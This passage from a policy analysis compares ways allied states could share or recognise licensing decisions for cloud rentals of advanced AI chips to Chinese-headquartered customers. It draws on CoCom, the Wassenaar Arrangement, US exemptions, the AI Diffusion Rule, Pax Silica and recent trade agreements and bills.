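Customers could also divide their orders. If the Shanghai group rented 700 H100s from the Japanese provider and 700 from a German one, each service would supply 11.1 million TPP, for a total of 22.2 million. Neither the Japanese nor the German government would know the total unless they compared records. A provider could escape the rule by moving the data centre into a Malaysian subsidiary, so the rule would have to go by the provider's ultimate parent, as BIS does with customers.

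### One lead state, with recognition by the others

Under this arrangement, the members would agree on how to choose the lead state and would treat its licence as their own. Japan would be the natural lead in the example because it can get the provider's records from every site. The provider would apply once, in Tokyo, and BIS would not require a second application. If Malaysia had joined, it would send inspectors when Japan needed them.

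The difficulty is that the United States would have to trust Japan's decisions. A Japanese approval would give a Chinese-headquartered company the use of American-designed chips even if BIS would have refused. If BIS had a veto, the United States would keep the control it has now and Japan would only process the applications.

One compromise is to treat refusals and approvals differently. A refusal by any member could bind them all, so if Tokyo rejected the Shanghai group's request, the group could not take it to Frankfurt. An approval could take effect unless another member objected within, say, 30 days and gave its evidence. Members would still argue about borderline customers, but only when one of them had a specific concern.

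Japan, Malaysia, the EU and the UK have no licence for ordinary commercial rentals, so they would also have to create one before BIS could recognise it in place of its own.

| | Chip's state of origin | Host state | Provider's home state | Lead state (here Japan) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides in the example | United States | Malaysia | Japan | Japan, and the others accept |
| Main gap | Chips from designers outside the coalition | Data centres outside it | Providers outside it | Providers outside it |
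| Duplicate licences | None, if other states drop their claims | One for each host | None for a single provider | None |
| Knowledge of the customer | Second-hand | Good, if the host requires records | Good for all the provider's sites | Good, and better if members share records |
| Enforcement | Withholding future chips | Inspections and operating permits | Fines and prosecution at home | Japan's powers, plus help from members |
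| Consent | Weak where the host has not agreed | Strong | Strong, though the host may object | Strong among members |

Recognition is the best option in theory, but only among states that trust one another, and it does not cover an Indonesian or Singaporean provider whose government has not joined. BIS could cover those providers by keeping its own licence requirement and waiving it for providers whose home state is trusted and has an equivalent requirement. It has already done something similar for other technologies.

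### CoCom and the Wassenaar Arrangement

During the Cold War, the United States and 16 allies restricted sales to the Soviet bloc through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom). Just Security's *It Takes More Than Two to Tango* describes it as voluntary and informal. Its members reviewed shared lists of controlled goods and coordinated their licensing. They also examined one another's licence applications and could block a proposed export, according to CSIS's *Meeting the Technology Transfer Challenge*. (CSIS is the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank in Washington.)

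Under CoCom's procedure, the Japanese provider in the example would apply in Tokyo, and Japan would submit the case to a committee where any member could veto it. The veto closes gaps between the members' controls because none of them can approve what another opposes, but a member could also misuse it to block a competitor's sale.

"Voluntary" needs some qualification, because the US Battle Act of 1951 threatened to end all military, economic and financial aid to any country that let controlled technology go to the Soviet bloc, as Just Security notes.

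Companies could also need a second application under CoCom. The United States kept its own controls on the reexport of American parts, so a European manufacturer could need Washington's permission as well as its own government's. These controls led to the pipeline dispute of the early 1980s. In 1988, nearly four decades after CoCom began, Congress dropped the requirement for reexports to countries that ran CoCom's controls, accepting its close allies' controls in place of American ones.

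CoCom dissolved after the fall of the Soviet Union, and the Wassenaar Arrangement followed in 1996. It has 42 members, including Russia but not China. Members set a list of sensitive goods and technology by consensus, and each decides for itself whether to grant a licence. Members tell one another about some of their refusals, but one member may still approve a sale that another has refused. Russia has vetoed updates to the list since 2022.

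A shared control list would not help much with cloud rentals if each state made its own licensing decisions. If Japan refused the Shanghai group, Germany could still let a German provider take the order. The Wassenaar Arrangement also has the wrong members for this purpose, because it includes Japan and the United States but not Malaysia or Singapore.

The United States has therefore made smaller deals outside the Wassenaar Arrangement. It acted alone in announcing chip controls in October 2022 and within months had agreements from Japan, the Netherlands and Taiwan, according to CSIS's *Wa, Wa, Wassenaar!*. The Netherlands was slow to change its rules. According to Just Security, Chinese companies used the delay to stockpile older Dutch lithography machines, which print circuits on silicon, and have since used them to make more advanced chips than the machines could normally produce. The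 Dutch controls did not cover those models until September 2024.

A delay would do less lasting damage with rentals, because a provider can close an account on the day its government's rule takes effect.

### American exemptions for allies with matching controls

In December 2024 BIS extended US jurisdiction to more foreign-made chip-making equipment through new versions of the FDPR. It exempted shipments from more than thirty countries that had comparable controls or that it expected to cooperate, including Japan and the Netherlands. Shipments from South Korea, Taiwan, Singapore and Malaysia were not exempt. A Dutch toolmaker therefore deals with the Dutch licensing authority for sales that would require a South Korean competitor to apply to BIS.

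Three months earlier, BIS had created a licence exception called Implemented Export Controls. It lets companies send certain quantum computers, chip-making tools and related technology, without an individual licence, to countries that have adopted matching controls in their own law. BIS publishes a list of the eligible countries.

Neither measure covers AI chips or rentals, but both show that BIS can leave licensing to another state without an act of Congress or a treaty. It could add a similar exception to its control on data centres. If Japan began to license large rentals to Chinese-headquartered customers, a supplier could ship H100s to the Japanese provider without a BIS licence, and Japan would decide whether the customer could rent them. BIS would no longer decide on individual customers, but it could cancel the exception if Japan approved too many customers that BIS distrusted.

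The power to cancel an exception makes this approach attractive to Washington but less attractive to everyone else. A Japanese company that relies on an exception to build a data centre has no assurance that the exception will remain in force for as long as the data centre operates.

### The AI Diffusion Rule's tiers

The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 was the most elaborate US attempt to sort countries and companies by trust. It put 18 allies, including Japan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Taiwan, in the most favoured group. Most other countries, including Malaysia and Singapore, each faced a limit on advanced chip imports of about 790 million TPP, or some 50,000 H100s, through 2027. China and other countries under a US arms embargo remained largely shut out.

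ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Implements Additional Due Diligence Measures* explains that one licence exception covered chips for companies that were located in a listed allied country and had their own or their ultimate parent's headquarters in one. The Japanese provider could have used it for a data centre in Osaka but not for one in Malaysia, and a Malaysian company could not have used it in Osaka.

A company from the favoured group could apply for a special status that let it put up to 7 per cent of its AI computing power in any one country of the middle group, and up to 25 per cent in all of them together. This suited large providers much better than small ones, because to keep 1,000 H100s in Malaysia, the Japanese provider would have needed the equivalent of about 14,300 worldwide (1,000 ÷ 0.07).

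This arrangement divided privileges, but BIS kept all the decisions. BIS reasoned that some risk of theft or diversion remained even when the buyer was a vetted company in an allied country with robust export controls. If BIS still believes this, it will find it hard to hand a decision to the Japanese government.

BIS never enforced the rule, and Morrison Foerster report that industry and US partners and allies had protested against it. The November rule still considers where a provider is headquartered but reduces the favoured countries to one, so a Japanese provider operating in Malaysia now gets no advantage from being Japanese.

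### Pax Silica

The main coalition today is Pax Silica, an American initiative to secure the supply chains behind AI, from minerals to data centres. *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026), a timeline by the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, lists the first signatories in December 2025 as the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel. By August 2026 there were 25 signatories. The European Commission signed for the EU in June (*Commission signs Pax Silica declaration*, 2026), but national authorities still issue the EU's export licences.

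Pax Silica's members have committed to very little that affects cloud rentals. NE Global's *U.S. launches "Pax Silica" initiative to unleash AI potential* reprints the original declaration, in which they recognise the importance of coordinating how they enforce their policies to protect sensitive technology from "undue access" by countries or entities of concern. They also want data centres that are free from such countries' control. A Shanghai company's login might count as undue access, but the declaration doesn't mention export controls or remote use, and it doesn't make any member responsible for preventing access.

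Another version of the *Pax Silica Declaration*, on a Lithuanian government website, has softer wording. It omits the phrase "countries or entities of concern" and refers to cooperation on enforcement, rather than coordination as in the original. The signatories still want "trusted" data centres, but the text no longer says these should be free from particular countries' control. The changes may have made it easier for governments to sign without appearing to name China as a threat.

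The Elcano Royal Institute's *Pax Silica* calls the declaration a non-binding statement of intent that introduces no new semiconductor policies. The Center for European Policy Analysis's *Pax Silica* criticizes its vague commitments and notes that Taiwan, the Netherlands and Germany, all central to chip manufacturing, were not among the founders. The practical projects so far concern goods and investment. One of them, Pax Pass, is for partners that ship AI products through Panama (The National, 2026).

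Membership did not ease US licence requirements. Singapore was a founding signatory, but 11 months later BIS put it on the November rule's list of five countries. Japan was also a founding signatory, but the Japanese provider still needs a licence for Malaysia.

### Singapore as a standard for trusted data centres

Jacob Helberg, the US Under Secretary of State for Economic Affairs, who inaugurated Pax Silica, told Asia-Pacific journalists on 1 December 2026 that Washington wanted Singapore "to shape the standard for trusted AI data centres". *US sees Singapore as setting the standard for AI data centres* (Garekar, 2026) also quotes him on remote access: "Knowing where a chip is installed answers only half the question." The other half, he said, is who can use it from the other side of the world.

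Helberg's remark at the briefing goes further than the declaration, but he did not say what the standard would require or whether a data centre that met it would need fewer licences. He also works for the State Department, and the Commerce Department decides on export licences.

Singapore's Prime Minister Lawrence Wong said the country could facilitate US checks on how companies there use advanced chips. According to AsiaOne's *Singapore can shape standard for trusted AI data centres* (2026), he added that Singapore was not there to enforce other countries' export controls but would ensure that businesses complied with those countries' requirements. These two statements are hard to reconcile unless Singapore means to help with access and evidence while leaving the decision, and the penalty under US law, to the United States.

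A workable split for a data centre in Singapore would be for BIS to decide about the customer and for Singaporean officials to arrange the visit. BIS would get better information without giving Singapore any say over the threshold, the list of customers or the outcome.

### Trade agreements and bills in Congress

Washington has also used trade agreements to make partners copy its controls. Taiwan has agreed to align its export controls with the FDPR on semiconductors and equipment, according to Global Taiwan Institute's *What's in the New US-Taiwan Agreement on Reciprocal Trade* (2026). Taiwanese officials could then apply a rule that matches the American one when a factory in Taiwan ships H100s to Malaysia. Unless BIS also waives its own requirement, the shipper will have to satisfy two authorities when one could have been enough.

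The text of a US agreement with Malaysia goes further. Hector (2025), a critic of the agreement, quotes Article 5.2 as requiring Malaysia to "align with all unilateral export controls in force by the US". Read literally, that could oblige Malaysia to enforce BIS's control on data centres, so the United States would write the rule and Malaysia would apply it. But the text is a year older than the control, and Malaysia could argue that it agreed only to the controls in force at the time. The Malaysian trade ministry, MITI, interprets the neighbouring article on sanctions narrowly, so that Malaysia acts under its own law and after talks with Washington. MITI would probably want to interpret Article 5.2 narrowly too.

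Two bills that the House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced in April 2026 would put pressure on the countries that make chip-making equipment. As Just Security explains, the STRIDE Act would direct the State Department to agree with allies on shared objectives for controls across the chip supply chain. The MATCH Act would give allies 240 days to align with US restrictions on Chinese chipmakers. If they failed, the Commerce Department would have to assert jurisdiction over their equipment exports. The Dutch cabinet opposes the MATCH Act as an infringement of Dutch sovereignty.

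Few of these efforts would directly change the Japanese provider's position:

| Effort | What it covers | Does it address remote access? |
|---|---|---|
| Pax Silica declaration | Supply chains, investment and trusted networks | Not expressly |
| Helberg's proposal for Singapore | Trusted AI data centres | Yes, but without any published requirements |
| US-Taiwan agreement | Taiwan's controls on chips and equipment | Only through shipments of the chips |
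| US-Malaysia agreement | Alignment with US export controls | Possibly, if it includes later US rules |
| STRIDE Act | Chip equipment, materials, design tools and staff | No |
| MATCH Act | Chip-making equipment | No |

### Plans for a new regime

Researchers have called for a successor to CoCom for years. Wolf and Weinstein, in *Authority for Plurilateral Controls and a Multilateral Export Control Regime Are Needed*, argue that the joint response to Russia's invasion of Ukraine gave a core group of allies an opportunity to create one. CSIS's *Establishing a New Multilateral Export Control Regime* evaluates five options and finds none clearly best, but settles on an "Economic and Technology Security Regime".

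CSIS's *Notes on Creating an Export Control Regime* gives the most practical advice, which is to start with the few states that make the technology and share political principles. It cites the Missile Technology Control Regime, which also began small, and a now dormant arrangement between the United States and Japan on high-performance computing. A president would announce the plan, and a formal proposal on members, meetings and subjects would follow immediately.

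C4ISRNET's *Adopt a treaty for semiconductor export control* (2024) proposes a binding treaty. A treaty would make it harder for a member to back out when a large customer appears. But governments would have to negotiate, ratify and later amend it, while Nvidia releases new chips every year or two. A short treaty on who decides, with the thresholds in an annex that officials can change, would keep up more easily.

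Plans that start with chip makers are better suited to controlling shipments than rentals. Even if the US, Japan, Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands agreed on which chips to control, they would not learn from the agreement who rents chips in Malaysian data centers. Each would also need a domestic law on cloud services.

### Sharing records instead of decisions

A more modest agreement could follow the US CLOUD Act, which requires providers to hand over data they control, wherever it is stored. The Act also allows agreements under which one country's authorities can send an order directly to a provider in the other, and the second country removes the legal obstacles to complying. The United States has such agreements with Britain and Australia.

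In a version for chips, BIS could ask the Japanese provider how many H100s the Shanghai group was using, and Japan would have agreed beforehand that answering broke no Japanese law. Japan could send the same kind of request to an American provider. If members pooled the answers, they could also find a customer that had rented 700 chips from each of two companies.

The existing agreements would need substantial rewriting. They deal with serious crime, whereas export officials would want regular reports on large customers, most of whom are not suspected of anything. Japan might accept such reporting for rentals above 12 million TPP, but probably not for every small business with a cloud account. A revised agreement also would not settle which state decides once the records show a customer in Shanghai, though officials with the same facts should disagree less often.

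### Unequal power

A coalition led by the United States could end up with allies simply approving American decisions. The Battle Act put pressure on allies by threatening to cut off aid, and the MATCH Act would do so by setting a deadline. Just Security argues that allies would assert their sovereignty by adopting matching controls in their own law, which would also make the FDPR unnecessary. This argument is good if the allies help write the controls, but much weaker if they just copy American ones within 240 days.

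Some allies can insist on helping to draft the rules. CSIS (2025) points out that the Netherlands, Germany, South Korea, Japan and Taiwan control key points in the supply chain, so American controls depend on what these countries can do. The Netherlands has leverage because it supplies lithography machines that nobody else makes. Malaysia has less leverage because it offers land and electricity, which a cloud company can find elsewhere.

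### Free riding

If Japan refuses the Shanghai group and South Korea approves it, a South Korean provider gets the contract. An American official once compared unilateral controls to "damming half the river", and a coalition with one lax member has the same problem. Members could reduce the problem by reporting every large approval to one another, and BIS could apply its own licence requirement to providers from any member that broke its commitments.

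The United States could be the largest free rider, because it requires no export licence when a Shanghai company rents H100s in Virginia. Japan would be asking its providers to turn away customers whom American companies could lawfully accept in the United States. A coalition that licenses rentals would therefore struggle to stay together unless Congress passed a law like the Remote Access Security Act or American providers accepted the same limits in another form.

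### Different views of China

Governments agree most easily about customers who build weapons. *Plurilateral Controls and a New Export Control Regime Are Needed* calls controls on items with a clear connection to weapons "classical", and these controls are the purpose of the existing regimes.

The same article describes foreign policy controls, such as those supporting US sanctions on Iran and Cuba, as largely unilateral. The Shanghai group's case falls between the two. BIS treats the group as a security risk because of where its headquarters is, while another government may see it as an ordinary company trying to improve its shopping assistant.

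Fear of retaliation adds to the reluctance. The Netherlands worries that alignment would complicate its relations with China, which can now punish companies for carrying out foreign measures it considers improper. Just Security argues that harmonised national controls would remove China's grounds for using those rules. Such controls would weaken China's legal complaint, since Japan, for example, has a clear right to regulate a Japanese company. But China can also retaliate by delaying rare earth licences, which doesn't require a legal argument about jurisdiction.

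The members could start with the customers they agree on, such as military and intelligence bodies and the companies that work for them, and leave the rest to national policy. The Japanese provider would then need only Japan's decision for a military customer, but it would still need a US licence for a large commercial customer from Shanghai. This narrow agreement would be easy to sign, but it would remove few of the duplicate claims because most of the rental market is probably commercial.

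### Hosts outside the coalition

A group limited to chip-making states would exclude many of the countries where the chips are located. This would shorten negotiations, but Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand would be expected to supply the inspectors for rules they had not discussed.

The coalition could offer host states a limited membership. A host would require records of large rentals, allow joint inspections and report what it found. In return, its data centres would get chips without individual licences, regardless of who owned the centres. Malaysia was already considering a law to monitor data centres before the November rule appeared, so it might not find these conditions very demanding.

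BIS has so far relied more on penalties than on rewards. The summary of the BIS rule doesn't describe how a cooperative country could get off the list of five. Helberg promised continued access to "trustworthy entities", which means companies, not countries. A Malaysian minister who has to fund inspectors cannot tell from this what the country would get in return.
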